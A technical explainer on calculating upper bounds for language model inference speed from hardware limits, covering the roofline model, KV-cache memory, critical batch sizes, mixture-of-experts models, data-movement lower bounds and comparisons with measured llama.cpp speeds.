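# Hardware upper bounds on neural network inference speed, and their use in estimating AI capability from compute

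## What limits how fast a neural network can run

Inference is running a trained neural network on new input. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed during inference. A large language model has billions of weights, and most of the work of inference is multiplying them by other numbers and adding up the products. Running an input through the network once is called a forward pass. How long it takes depends on the network, the program that runs it, and a few physical properties of the machine. From the network and these physical properties, an engineer can calculate a speed that no program running that network on that machine will exceed, often without running anything.

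### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. A forward pass, one run of the network, gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A KV cache lets the program avoid reprocessing the whole text on every pass. In the part of the network called attention, a new token uses two lists of numbers from each earlier token, the earlier token's key and value. These do not change once computed, so the program stores them and reads them back for every new token. For a text of n tokens, the cache makes the attention work grow with n² instead of n³ and the work in the other layers grow with n instead of n², according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online book on running models on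 Google's TPU chips.

With a cache, inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, fills the cache and produces the first new token. The length of this stage determines how long the user waits for that token, according to an article in ACM Queue. In the second, decode, the chip produces one token per forward pass, because each token depends on the one before.

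A server usually decodes sequences from several users in the same forward pass, and the number of sequences is the batch size. It reads the weights from memory only once per pass, whatever the batch size. But it has to read a separate KV cache for each sequence, and these caches are large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, stores about 500 KB per token according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), so the cache for a text of 50,000 tokens takes up about 25 GB.

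### Four hardware limits

The arithmetic rate of a chip is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, each an addition or a multiplication) it can perform per second. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move between main memory and the arithmetic units. Its memory capacity is the number of bytes main memory can hold. The fourth limit, which applies when a network is too large for one chip, is the bandwidth and delay of the links that chips use to exchange partial results.

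The TPU v5e, one of the Google chips in *How To Scale Your Model*, can do 197 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It has 16 GiB (about 17 GB) of memory, which it can read at 0.82 TB per second. In the time it takes to fetch a single 2-byte weight, it could do 480 operations. Arithmetic speed has been growing faster than memory bandwidth for years. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. For the links between chips, they stress delay more than bandwidth, because decode sends small, frequent messages.

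### The roofline bound

The standard way to combine the first two limits is the roofline model, which began with Samuel Williams's work as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to know how scientific programs would run on IBM's forthcoming Cell processor. He had neither the chip nor a simulator, so he calculated bounds and published the results in 2006. He then worked on showing the bottlenecks in a diagram, which his adviser David Patterson named "Roofline" (Berkeley Lab, *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts*). Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), *Roofline*, made the model standard.

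Suppose that a program performs W operations and moves Q bytes between main memory and the chip. The arithmetic takes at least W / P_peak seconds, where P_peak is the chip's highest arithmetic rate. Moving the data takes at least Q / BW seconds, where BW is the memory bandwidth. A chip can fetch data while it calculates, so in the best case the two activities overlap completely and the program takes as long as the slower of them:

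T ≥ max(W / P_peak, Q / BW)

The program's speed P is W / T. Dividing W by each of the two times gives

P ≤ min(P_peak, (W / Q) × BW)

The ratio W / Q is the operational intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. Many authors call it arithmetic intensity, but Williams and colleagues avoided that term because it was defined by traffic between the processor and its caches, the small fast memories on the chip. They wanted to count only traffic between the caches and main memory. The derivation has hardly changed since. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), slides from Argonne National Laboratory's training programme for supercomputing, still begins by assuming perfect overlap.

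On a log-log plot against operational intensity, the bound rises in a straight line and then runs flat. It flattens at the ridge point, where the intensity equals P_peak / BW. Programs are memory bound below that intensity and compute bound above it, and faster arithmetic units would not speed up a memory-bound program. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors that fitted the same socket and so had the same memory channels. The newer Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the arithmetic rate of the X2, which moved the ridge point from about 1 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. Programs with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the extra arithmetic.

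One of their test programs makes a convenient small example. It simulates heat spreading through a block of material, which it represents as a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 points, and it updates each point from its own value and those of its six neighbours. An update takes 8 operations. The caches keep the neighbours at hand, so the traffic to main memory comes to three 8-byte numbers per point: the old value, the slot for the new value, and the new value on its way back. That makes 8 / 24, or 0.33 FLOP per byte. The X4 has an instruction that writes the result without first loading the slot, which cuts the traffic to 16 bytes and raises the intensity to 0.50. With a measured bandwidth of 17.6 GB/s the ceiling is then

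0.50 FLOP/byte × 17.6 GB/s = 8.8 billion FLOP/s

against a peak of 74 billion. However well anyone writes this program, it will use at most 12% of the chip's arithmetic. After heavy tuning it reached 8.0 billion.

Williams and colleagues ran four programs on four machines, and none of the sixteen results exceeded its upper bound. On the X4, multiplying a sparse matrix (a matrix of mostly zeros) by a vector used 16.8 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The paper lists the machine's bandwidth as 17.6 GB/s in one table and 16.6 GB/s in another. With the lower figure, the program would have exceeded its bound by about 1%, so the reliability of such a bound depends on how accurately the bandwidth was measured.

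A processor's peak rate can also be a poor guide to its actual speed. On the same multiplication, an Intel Xeon with a peak of 75 billion FLOP/s reached 2.8 billion, while a Sun processor with a peak of 19 billion but far more memory bandwidth reached 7.3 billion.

### Why decode is slow and batches help

*RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen et al., 2026) applies the formula unchanged to language models. During decode, the chip fetches every weight for each new token and uses it for about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At 2 bytes per weight, that is about 1 FLOP per byte. The ridge point of a TPU v5e is 240 FLOPs per byte, so a single sequence can use at most about 1/240 of the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

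Batching reduces the time spent reading weights per sequence. If 50 sequences share a forward pass, each weight is read from memory once but used in 50 times as much arithmetic, and the intensity rises to about 50. It reaches the ridge point at the critical batch size, where reading the weights takes as long as doing the arithmetic. For the TPU v5e at 16 bits, that is 240 sequences, which How To Scale Your Model calls difficult to achieve outside bulk work. Prefill gets the same benefit without batching sequences, because the tokens of one prompt share the weights. Prompts of more than 240 tokens are common, so prefill is usually compute bound.

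A larger batch does not relieve the bottleneck of reading the KV cache, because the arithmetic and the amount of cache to read grow in the same proportion. The arithmetic intensity of attention in decode therefore stays near 1. Long texts also slow generation because there is more cache to read for each token. Reading the cache is not always the limit. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV-cache management, also lists memory capacity, scheduling overhead and link delays when part of the cache is on another device.

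### Fit, per-user speed and aggregate throughput

People who ask how fast a machine runs a model may want to know whether the model and its caches fit in memory, how many tokens per second one sequence receives (the per-user speed), or how many tokens per second all sequences on the machine receive together (the aggregate throughput). The answers depend on different properties of the hardware, and the two speeds can differ by large factors.

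How To Scale Your Model has a worked case with Llama 2-13B, an older Meta model, on eight TPU v5e chips. The weights take 26 GB at 16 bits, and a full cache of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB per sequence. Together the chips hold about 137 GB and move 6.56 TB per second. When memory is the limit, one decode step cannot take less time than

(weights + batch size × cache per sequence) / bandwidth

The calculation assumes that the eight chips pool their memory and bandwidth and exchange results with no overhead, so it overestimates the machine's speed. The per-user speeds below follow from the step times.

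| Batch size | Memory needed (GB) | Shortest step (ms) | Per-user speed (tokens/s) | Aggregate throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 5.0 | 201 | 201 |
| 8 | 80 | 12.1 | 82 | 659 |
| 16 | 133 | 20.3 | 49 | 788 |
| 32 | 240 (does not fit) | 36.7 | 27 | 873 |
| 240 | 1,634 (does not fit) | 249 | 4 | 964 |

On this machine, the model can generate at most 201 tokens per second for a single user, or 788 in total for a batch of 16. It can't reach both speeds at once, since each user in the batch gets only 49 tokens per second. Memory capacity limits the batch to 16, but even with unlimited memory and the same bandwidth, the total would never pass about 980 tokens per second, because the machine would be spending nearly all its time reading caches.

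Memory capacity can sharply limit how many users a system serves at once. *Challenges in Deploying Long-Context Transformers* (2024) compares texts of 4,000 and 50,000 tokens on the same hardware. With the longer texts, the number of users whose caches fit in memory drops from about 20 to 1. The time to decode an answer rises only from 8.5 to 9.8 seconds, but the wait for prefill grows from 0.89 to 14.1 seconds.

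### What makes a figure an upper bound

An upper bound on speed may be too high but never too low, so it should count only the time that no program can avoid. The roofline counts time for arithmetic and for traffic to main memory, and leaves out everything else. Real programs are also slowed by many things it omits. For example, How To Scale Your Model acknowledges that Google's own compiler does not overlap reading and calculating perfectly. Williams and colleagues drew extra ceilings under the roofline for optimisations that a programmer might fail to make. On the Opteron X2, the peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s falls to 8.8 billion if a program does not balance its additions and multiplications, and to 2.2 billion if it also leaves the chip's parallel instructions unused.

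The bound holds for a stated model, number precision, algorithm and machine, and changing any of them requires a new calculation. If groups of five attention heads in Llama 2-13B shared one set of keys and values, similar to the sharing in later Llama models, the cache would shrink fivefold and a batch of 64 would fit. The same eight chips could then produce up to 3,757 tokens per second instead of 788, with each user getting 59 instead of 49. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two doubles the rate at which the chip can read the weights. Changing the algorithm raised the bound for the heat simulation by 50%. When a program seems to run faster than its bound, the first thing to check is whether it still matches the assumptions used in the calculation.

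A calculated upper bound can also be too low if the calculation overstates how much data the hardware must read. The table's figures are based on 8,192 tokens of cache for every sequence. Most conversations are shorter, and a server that reads only the part of the cache in use will exceed those figures. For such a server, they are worst-case estimates, and a true upper bound would have to assume the shortest texts the server handles.

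These distinctions matter when estimating AI capabilities from hardware. A language model works by producing tokens, so multiplying the maximum tokens per second per chip by the number of chips gives an upper bound on how much text a given model could generate per second. The maximum speed per user limits how quickly a single copy could finish a long task. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* uses such hardware limits, including the delay on links between chips, to explain why companies don't serve their models much faster. These limits don't measure the quality of the output, because two models of the same size and design have the same maximum speed on a given machine even if one solves problems the other can't.

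## One language model on one chip: a bound computed from the model's description

The roofline bound depends on how many operations a program performs and how many bytes it moves. For most software, an engineer has to measure these numbers. A dense language model, which uses all its weights for every token, repeats the same matrix multiplications whatever the text, so both numbers can be calculated from its published description. Static analysis means deriving these numbers, and the speed limit they imply, without running the model.

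The description can be very detailed. *RoofLang* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns a model into a graph with one node per operation. Each node lists the sizes of the operation's inputs and outputs, its FLOP count, and the bytes it reads and writes. A simulator then works through the graph in order. For a single chip, the short configuration file that comes with a model is usually enough to compute the bound.

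This example runs Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, on a single NVIDIA H100, with each weight stored in one byte. This data-centre chip performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, reads its main memory at 3.35 TB/s and holds 80 GB. *How fast can an LLM go?* criticises NVIDIA's datasheets for giving twice that arithmetic rate, which applies to sparse matrices, where the chip can skip zeros. Llama's matrices are not sparse, so the lower figure applies.

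### Counting weights and operations

Llama 3 70B represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, which passes through 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has 64 heads, which run the attention calculation in parallel on 128 numbers each. Every head has its own query, which it compares with the keys of earlier tokens, but groups of eight heads share one key and one value. The key and value matrices are therefore each an eighth the size of the query matrix. The feed-forward part has three matrices, which convert between 8,192 and 28,672 numbers. Before the first layer, an embedding table supplies the starting list for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the list into a score for every token that could come next.

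| Part | Calculation | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 128,256 × 8,192 | 1.05 |
| Attention | 80 × 8,192 × (8,192 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 8,192) | 12.08 |
| Feed-forward | 80 × 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 | 56.37 |
| Output matrix | 8,192 × 128,256 | 1.05 |
| Total | | 70.55 |

The embedding table takes up memory, but the chip looks up only one row of it per token. For this reason, *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) leaves the table out of its bandwidth calculation for Mistral 7B, a smaller model. Leaving it out here too means the chip reads 69.5 billion weights in each forward pass. (*How fast can an LLM go?* uses 69.3 billion for the same model, 0.3% less.) Counting all 70.55 billion would make the speed limit about 1.5% too low, so a program could exceed it. Some models, such as Cohere's Command-R, use one matrix for both the embedding and the output, so the whole matrix has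 to be counted.

At two operations per weight, each token requires 2 × 69.5 = 139 billion FLOP for the weights. Attention also compares the token's queries with every earlier key and combines the earlier values. Epoch AI counts 4 × layers × heads × head size FLOP for each earlier token, or 2.6 million here. With 8,192 earlier tokens, attention adds 21 billion FLOP, 15% of the total for the weights. The remaining steps, such as normalisation, require few enough operations to ignore.

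### The critical batch size

Reading 69.5 GB at 3.35 TB/s takes 20.7 milliseconds, and the 139 billion operations take 0.07 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most 48 tokens per second for a single sequence, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

In general, for N weights of p bytes each, a batch of b sequences, memory bandwidth B and arithmetic rate C, one decode step takes at least

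t = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

Epoch AI's model of inference costs starts from this expression, which ignores the KV cache and so applies only to short texts. While the first term is the larger one, extra sequences are free, and each still gets 48 tokens per second. Once the second term takes over, the step gets longer in proportion to the batch, and the aggregate throughput stays at C / 2N, about 14,200 tokens per second. The switch happens at the critical batch size b*, where the two terms are equal:

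pN / B = 2Nb* / C, so b* = pC / 2B

For the H100 at 8 bits, b* = 1 × 1,979 / (2 × 3.35) = 295. N cancels out, so the critical batch size is the same for every dense model on this chip, whether it has 8 billion weights or 70 billion. Epoch AI concludes that a server with plenty of requests should run at exactly this batch size. A larger batch makes every user wait longer without reducing the chip time per token, so extra requests should go to another copy of the model. Each token takes more chip time if the batch is smaller, and no user gets a faster answer.

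The number format changes the result. NVIDIA chips do 16-bit arithmetic at half the 8-bit rate, so a server that stores weights in 8 bits but calculates in 16 has a critical batch size of 148. How To Scale Your Model gives the same halving for the TPU v5e, from 240 to 120. If the weights are also 16-bit, b* returns to 295 but both speed limits halve, to 24 tokens per second for one sequence and about 7,100 in total. The weights would then take up 141 GB, too much to fit on the chip.

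The formula also covers prefill if b is the number of prompt tokens, so a prompt of more than 295 tokens makes the H100 compute bound. A prompt of 8,192 tokens needs 1.14 million billion FLOP for the weights. For attention, *How fast can an LLM go?* counts a comparison between each token and every other token. Llama's tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones, which halves the number of pairs, and Solmaz (2026) counts only those pairs in *Theoretical Upper Bounds for LLM Throughput*. An upper bound on speed needs the smaller count, which adds 0.09 million billion FLOP, so the prefill takes at least 0.62 seconds.

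### The KV cache and the memory that is left

The size of the KV cache for one sequence is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has eight key-value heads per layer, so at one byte per number it needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes per token, or 1.34 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens. A published figure for a larger model confirms the formula. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and the same eight key-value heads, which makes 16.9 billion bytes for 65,536 tokens. In binary gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes that is 15.75, exactly what *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) gives for one user of that model with 64K tokens of text.

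Sharing keys and values makes the cache much smaller. Without it, Llama 3 70B would store 1.3 MB per token. Command-R, which has no sharing, stores that much at 16 bits. *LLM inference speed of light* calculates that the last token of Command-R's advertised 200,000-token context would require reading 260 GB of cache, compared with 70 GB of weights. Mistral 7B also limits its cache by looking back only 4,096 tokens, so its cache reads stop growing at that length.

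Sharing also raises the operational intensity of attention. For each earlier token, Llama 3 70B performs 2.6 million FLOP on 163,840 bytes, or 16 FLOP per byte. Without sharing and at 16 bits, the intensity would be about 1 FLOP per byte. The chip's ridge point is 590 FLOP per byte, so attention in decode is still heavily memory bound. DeepSeek's models store a compressed list of numbers for each token instead of its keys and values. In DeepSeek-V3, this quadruples the arithmetic of attention and greatly shrinks the cache. Epoch AI expects models of this kind to be compute bound on long texts.

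With all its weights loaded, Llama 3 70B leaves 9.45 GB free on the H100, enough to cache about 57,600 tokens in total across all users, or seven sequences of 8,192 tokens. To generate one token for each user, the chip must read the weights and all seven full caches, which takes (69.5 + 9.4) / 3,350 seconds, or 23.6 milliseconds. Each user gets at most 42 tokens per second, and all seven together get at most 297. This uses about 2% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

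| Text per sequence (tokens) | Sequences that fit | Per-user speed (tokens/s) | Aggregate throughput (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 8,192 | 7 | 42 | 297 |
| 2,048 | 28 | 42 | 1,190 |
| 512 | 112 | 42 | 4,760 |
| 195 | 295 | 42 | 12,500 |

The per-user speed hardly changes because the memory is nearly full in every row, and the H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read 80 GB, whatever the data. To run at the critical batch size, the server would have to keep each prompt and its answer under 200 tokens combined.

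The limit of 48 tokens per second for one sequence is solid, since it depends on little besides the size of the weights. The total of about 300 depends on several assumptions about memory:

- Manufacturers often count memory in binary gigabytes, as *LLM inference speed of light* notes. If the H100's 80 GB are binary, they hold 85.9 billion bytes, 11 sequences fit, and the limit rises to 437 tokens per second.
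- The operating software also needs memory. Solmaz sets aside 8 GB for it in his examples, which are for desktop machines. On the H100 that would leave room for one sequence.
- Weights and cache can have different precisions. With a 16-bit cache only three sequences fit, and together they get at most 130 tokens per second.
- A server may reserve space for 8,192 tokens and read only the part in use. Seven users who have just started their conversations could get 337 tokens per second between them.

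Solmaz therefore uses two text lengths, one for the space a server reserves and one for the text it reads on average. He self-published the post, drafted it partly with AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors, but these formulas are simple enough to check by hand.

Differences in cache size can affect throughput more than differences in model size. Yang and colleagues simulated 64 of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips running several recent models. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 9.6 times the peak decode throughput of GLM-5.3 with texts of 64,000 tokens, and 16.7 times with a million tokens. It has 38% as many weights, but Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to its smaller cache, which lets more sequences fit in memory and reduces the data read for each token.

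For large batches, there are two ways to include the cache in the formula for a decode step. How To Scale Your Model treats attention and the other layers as separate stages and adds their times. In its example, a model with 30 billion weights runs on 16 TPU v5e chips and serves 256 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Reading the caches takes 16.2 milliseconds and the arithmetic on the weights takes 4.9, for a total of 21. But a chip might read the next layer's cache while it is still multiplying by the current layer's weights. If reading and arithmetic overlapped perfectly, the step would take only as long as the slower of the two. Reading everything, including the weights, takes 18.5 milliseconds, which is longer than all the arithmetic takes. That makes 18.5 milliseconds the safer lower bound on the time, though 21 is the more realistic forecast.

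### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models do not use all their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The arithmetic then depends on the active weights only. If s is the total number of experts divided by the number that each token uses, Epoch AI counts

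active weights = attention + feed-forward / s + output matrix

and 2 FLOP for each of them. The bytes are harder to count, because different sequences in a batch use different experts and the chip has to read every expert that at least one of them needs. One token misses a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s. If all tokens choose independently and all experts are equally popular, the whole batch misses it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b, so the chip reads on average a share

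1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of the expert weights. Take Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba with 35 billion weights of which 3 billion are active. It picks 8 of 256 experts per token, so s is 32. A single sequence reads 3% of the expert weights, and a batch of 17 reads 42%. In total, the 17 sequences read about 15.7 billion weights per pass, five times as many as one sequence.

Batching therefore helps much less than in a dense model. Solmaz estimates the speed of this model, stored at 4 bits, on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory but only 273 GB/s of bandwidth. He assumes that each session reads a 32,000-token text. One session could get 149 tokens per second. Seventeen sessions, the largest batch that leaves each at least 20 tokens per second, could get 346 in total, only 2.3 times as many. A batch of 64 would fit in memory and raise the total to 482, but each session would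 get only 7.5.

The critical batch size also rises. Once a batch is large enough to use nearly all the experts, the chip reads all 35 billion weights but calculates with only 3 billion per token, which raises the critical batch size by a factor of almost 12. On an H100 at 8 bits, it would be around 3,400 tokens instead of 295. A 2,000-token prompt would therefore be memory bound on this model, although it would be compute bound on a dense one.

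Solmaz points out that the expert formula gives an average, which weakens the bound. Conversations on similar topics may use the same experts, in which case the chip reads less than the formula predicts and could run faster than the calculated limit. A safe bound has to assume that all the tokens in the batch pick the same experts, so that the chip reads only the 3 billion active weights. Epoch AI notes that some models, including DeepSeek-V3, also have shared experts that every token uses, and these don't follow the formula.

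### When a byte count is a true minimum

Dividing bytes by bandwidth gives a minimum time for every program only if no program could move fewer bytes. For their heat simulation, Williams and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 8.8 billion FLOP/s by assuming 16 bytes of traffic per grid point, which is right for a program that finishes one time step for the whole grid before starting the next. A program could exceed that ceiling by taking a small block through several time steps while the block is in the cache. *Automated Derivation of Parametric Data Movement Lower Bounds for Affine Programs* (Olivry, Langou and colleagues, 2019) gives such a schedule for a similar simulation, with an operational intensity that grows with the cube root of the cache size.

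In matrix multiplication, the amount of data loaded also depends on the order of the work. To multiply two N × N matrices with three plain loops, a processor has to load at least N³ numbers if one matrix does not fit in its cache. If the program cuts the matrices into blocks that do fit, the traffic falls to 2N³/√S, where S is the number of values the cache can hold. Finding out whether any program could load less requires a minimum over all possible orders of the work.

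Hong and Kung found a way to calculate such minimums in 1981, with what they called the red-blue pebble game. Saha and Ye (2024), in *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, set out the rules. The board is a diagram of the computation, with a dot for every input and every result, and arrows from each value to the results that depend on it. A red pebble on a dot means that the value is in the cache, and a blue pebble means that it is in main memory. There are only S red pebbles. The player may

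- put a red pebble on a dot that has a blue one (a load),
- put a blue pebble on a dot that has a red one (a store),
- put a red pebble on a dot if all the dots that feed into it have red ones (a calculation),
- take away any pebble.

The game starts with blue pebbles on the inputs only and ends when the outputs have blue pebbles. The smallest number of loads and stores that completes the game is the minimum traffic for the computation.

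A counting argument gives a lower bound on the transfers needed, whatever the order of the operations. Any run of the program can be divided into stretches of S transfers each. During one stretch the processor can use at most 2S entries from each of the three matrices, S that are in the cache at the start or the end and S that it moves in between. Each multiplication can be represented as a point in a cube, with coordinates that give the rows and columns of the entries it uses. The multiplications in one stretch then cast a shadow of at most 2S points on each of three perpendicular sides of the cube, and a set with shadows that small contains at most (2S)^(3/2) points. The N³ multiplications therefore need at least N³ / (2S)^(3/2) stretches, or about 0.35 N³/√S transfers, apart from the last, incomplete stretch. Blocking is within a factor of six of this bound. Olivry and colleagues prove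 a higher lower bound of 2N³/√S, which equals what blocking achieves.

Their bound comes from a program, IOLB, which reads a computation's source code and derives a formula for a lower limit on its data traffic that holds for any order of the operations. They tested it on 30 standard programs and constructed the best schedules they could by hand. In 13 cases (their introduction says 11) the lower limit matched the hand-made schedule, which proves that both are optimal. In others the gap was large, up to a factor of 39 for a simulation of electromagnetic waves, and for two programs it grew without limit as the cache got larger. A gap can result from a weak bound or a poor schedule, and IOLB does not determine which. IOLB handles only code whose loop limits and array positions are simple linear formulas, and it assumes a machine with one cache and one main memory.

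The IOLB result useful for language models covers multiplying a matrix by a vector, which the chip does with each weight matrix when it decodes one sequence. The minimum amount of data the processor must load, according to IOLB, is the size of the input. Each matrix entry is used in one multiplication and one addition, so no reordering can do more than 2 FLOP per entry loaded. Olivry and colleagues compared their 30 programs with the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth on a typical Intel processor core. For six of them, including several of this type, even the highest theoretically possible ratio of arithmetic to data loaded was below the core's, so memory bandwidth will limit any implementation.

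All the tokens in an answer use the same weights, but a chip can't load each weight once and use it for the whole answer, because every weight contributes to the choice of a token and the next pass can't begin without that token. When a pass ends, the H100 has at most about 50 MB of weights in its on-chip cache and must read the rest of the 69.5 GB again. Counting a full read per pass therefore overstates the minimum by at most 0.07%. A program can get around this limit only by guessing the next tokens in advance, as speculative decoding does.

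The pebble argument gives different results for the KV cache in decode and prefill. In decode, a new token's query is compared with each stored key once, so the minimum traffic is again the size of the KV cache. In prefill, many queries are compared with the same keys. For N tokens, heads of size d and an on-chip cache that holds M numbers, Saha and Ye prove that the minimum traffic is proportional to N²d²/M when M is at least d². FlashAttention, in wide use since 2022, achieves this up to a constant factor. With d = 128 and 50 million one-byte numbers in the on-chip cache, the formula gives less traffic than writing out the results takes, unless the text is several hundred thousand tokens long. Bounds on prefill speed can therefore leave out attention traffic, as Solmaz does.

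Each of these minimums applies to a particular algorithm, because the pebble game starts from a fixed diagram and a different algorithm has a different diagram. For example, the argument above does not cover matrix multiplication methods that need fewer than N³ multiplications. Saha and Ye prove separately that these methods can't reduce the traffic of attention either, at least in the usual case where M is larger than d².

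IOLB also assumes that a program never calculates the same value twice. A language model could violate this assumption by recomputing all the keys and values in every pass instead of reading them from a KV cache. This would reduce memory traffic, but for a text of 8,192 tokens the recomputation would take the H100 about 0.6 seconds per token, while reading the cache takes 0.4 milliseconds.

### What the calculation leaves out

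A count from the model's description omits many things that slow down a real chip. *How fast can an LLM go?* lists several, including the time it takes to start each piece of work on the chip and hardware that falls short of its datasheet rates. Solmaz adds badly written code, scheduling delays and chips that slow down when they get hot. Epoch AI's model counts only traffic to main memory and ignores the on-chip caches. Finding out how close a program comes to the bound requires measurement.

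A prompt that many users share, such as a company's standard instructions to its chatbot, can make the calculated limit too low, as half-empty caches and popular experts can. If the server keeps one copy of the cache for that text, more sequences fit in memory than the formula allows, and a clever program may also read the copy once for all of them. A configuration file doesn't include these effects, because they depend on what people ask and how the server is set up. A more detailed description doesn't remove the problem. Yang and colleagues rely on whoever supplies a model's graph to ensure it is correct, and they assume that tokens spread evenly over the experts.

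## How close real programs come: predictions checked on measured machines

A measured speed above an upper bound refutes the bound, provided that the program meets the bound's assumptions. Speeds below the bound can't prove it, but the ratio of measured speed to bound shows how tight it is.

Most published studies report mean error, which measures how accurate a prediction is, not whether an upper bound holds. A calculated limit that is exactly twice the measured speed on every machine has a mean error of 100%, yet it holds on all of them. A prediction that comes within 5% on every machine but is too low on half of them is much more useful to someone buying hardware, but it fails as a bound half the time.

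### A limit calculated from the model file

In *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed models in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on personal computers. Its model files list the size of every matrix and the number of experts, so the data for a speed estimate are available before the model runs. The tests covered 53 combinations of model file and machine, using a MacBook Pro and a Mac Studio, both with Apple's M4 Max chip, and a PC with NVIDIA's RTX 5080 graphics card. Each test generated 128 tokens for one sequence, with 0, 4,096 or 16,384 tokens already in the context. Repeated decode runs differed by at most about 3%.

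Their simplest estimate is the memory bound, which is memory bandwidth divided by the combined size of the model file and the KV cache. They measured the bandwidth on each machine with a program that copies data. Their appendix lists the individual speeds, so anyone can check whether a measured speed exceeds the estimate. The table shows this comparison for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on the MacBook with an empty context. The copy test reached 380 GB/s on that machine, while Apple advertises 546 GB/s for this version of the chip.

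| Bits per weight (nominal) | File (GB) | Measured speed (tokens/s) | Bound from copy test (tokens/s) | Share reached | Bound from advertised bandwidth (tokens/s) | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.0 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 114% | 18.8 | 79% |
| 6 | 25.3 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 112% | 21.6 | 78% |
| 4 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 95% | 31.1 | 66% |
| 3 | 13.1 | 22.8 | 28.9 | 79% | 41.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 24.1 | 38.7 | 62% | 55.6 | 43% |

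At 8 and 6 bits, the model ran faster than the bandwidth measured by the copy test should allow. Decode doesn't need to read the full embedding table, but this explains only part of the excess. Even excluding the table, the chip read about 410 GB/s at 8 bits. The rest is probably because copying writes as much data as it reads, and memory loses time whenever it switches between the two, while decode almost only reads.

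A microbenchmark, a small program that exercises one part of the hardware, gives a tighter bound than the manufacturer's nameplate figure because it leaves out speed that the machine never delivers. But another program may use the memory better than the benchmark does and exceed that bound. The nameplate bound is looser but much safer, and it holds in every row of the table.

The lower rows show a different shortfall. Going from 8 bits to 2 shrinks the file to a third, but the model runs only 62% faster. The chip has to unpack compressed weights before calculating with them, and llama.cpp's code for the smallest formats processes weights more slowly than this machine's memory can deliver them. On the RTX 5080, the same 2-bit file reached 83% of the bound from the copy test.

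### Bounds that fail because the count is wrong

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model with a 63 GB file. Dividing the Mac Studio's copy bandwidth by the file size gives a bound of 6.3 tokens per second, but the model ran at 85 because each token uses only 4.9% of the weights. Counting only those weights raises the bound to 128 tokens per second, and the model reached two thirds of that. This count is safe to use for an upper bound, and for a single sequence it is also accurate.

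Another overcount appears on the RTX 5080, which has an advertised bandwidth of 960 GB/s. With 16,384 tokens in the context, an 8-bit Qwen3.5-9B ran at 84.9 tokens per second. By the study's count, the file and the cache total 11.7 GB, which would limit the card to 82.2 tokens per second even at its advertised bandwidth. The measured speed is higher, so the byte count must be too high. The file includes an embedding table of about 1.1 GB, which the card doesn't read in full for each token. The cache is also probably smaller than the 2.1 GB in the formula, because the 16,384 tokens of context added only 0.55 milliseconds to the time per token, enough time to read about 0.5 GB.

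Qiu and colleagues wanted to predict speed more than to bound it, so they fitted a correction factor for each machine and number format on 42 of the 53 combinations. They then predicted the speeds of the other 11, including model families absent from the fitting. The table gives the mean error in predicted decode speed on those 11.

| Method | MacBook | Mac Studio | RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, no fitting | 47% | 58% | 42% |
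| Whole file, fitted factors | 49% | 55% | 52% |
| Active weights only, fitted factors | 13% | 14% | 36% |

Fitting barely reduces the prediction error when the byte count is wrong. When the byte count used active weights, the error for dense models alone fell to 3% on the MacBook and 6% on the Mac Studio. Mixture-of-experts models were still hard to predict, with errors of 20% or more. The RTX figure comes from only two held-out models, and for one of them, Ling-mini, the method predicted 754 tokens per second but the measured speed was 446.

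Bandwidth explains most of the difference between machines. The RTX 5080 generated text 2.15 times as fast as the MacBook on average across the model files tested on both, and its copy bandwidth is 2.11 times as high. The speed ratio for individual models ranged from 1.76 to 3.26. Factors fitted on the other two machines predicted a machine's speed nearly as well as factors fitted on that machine.

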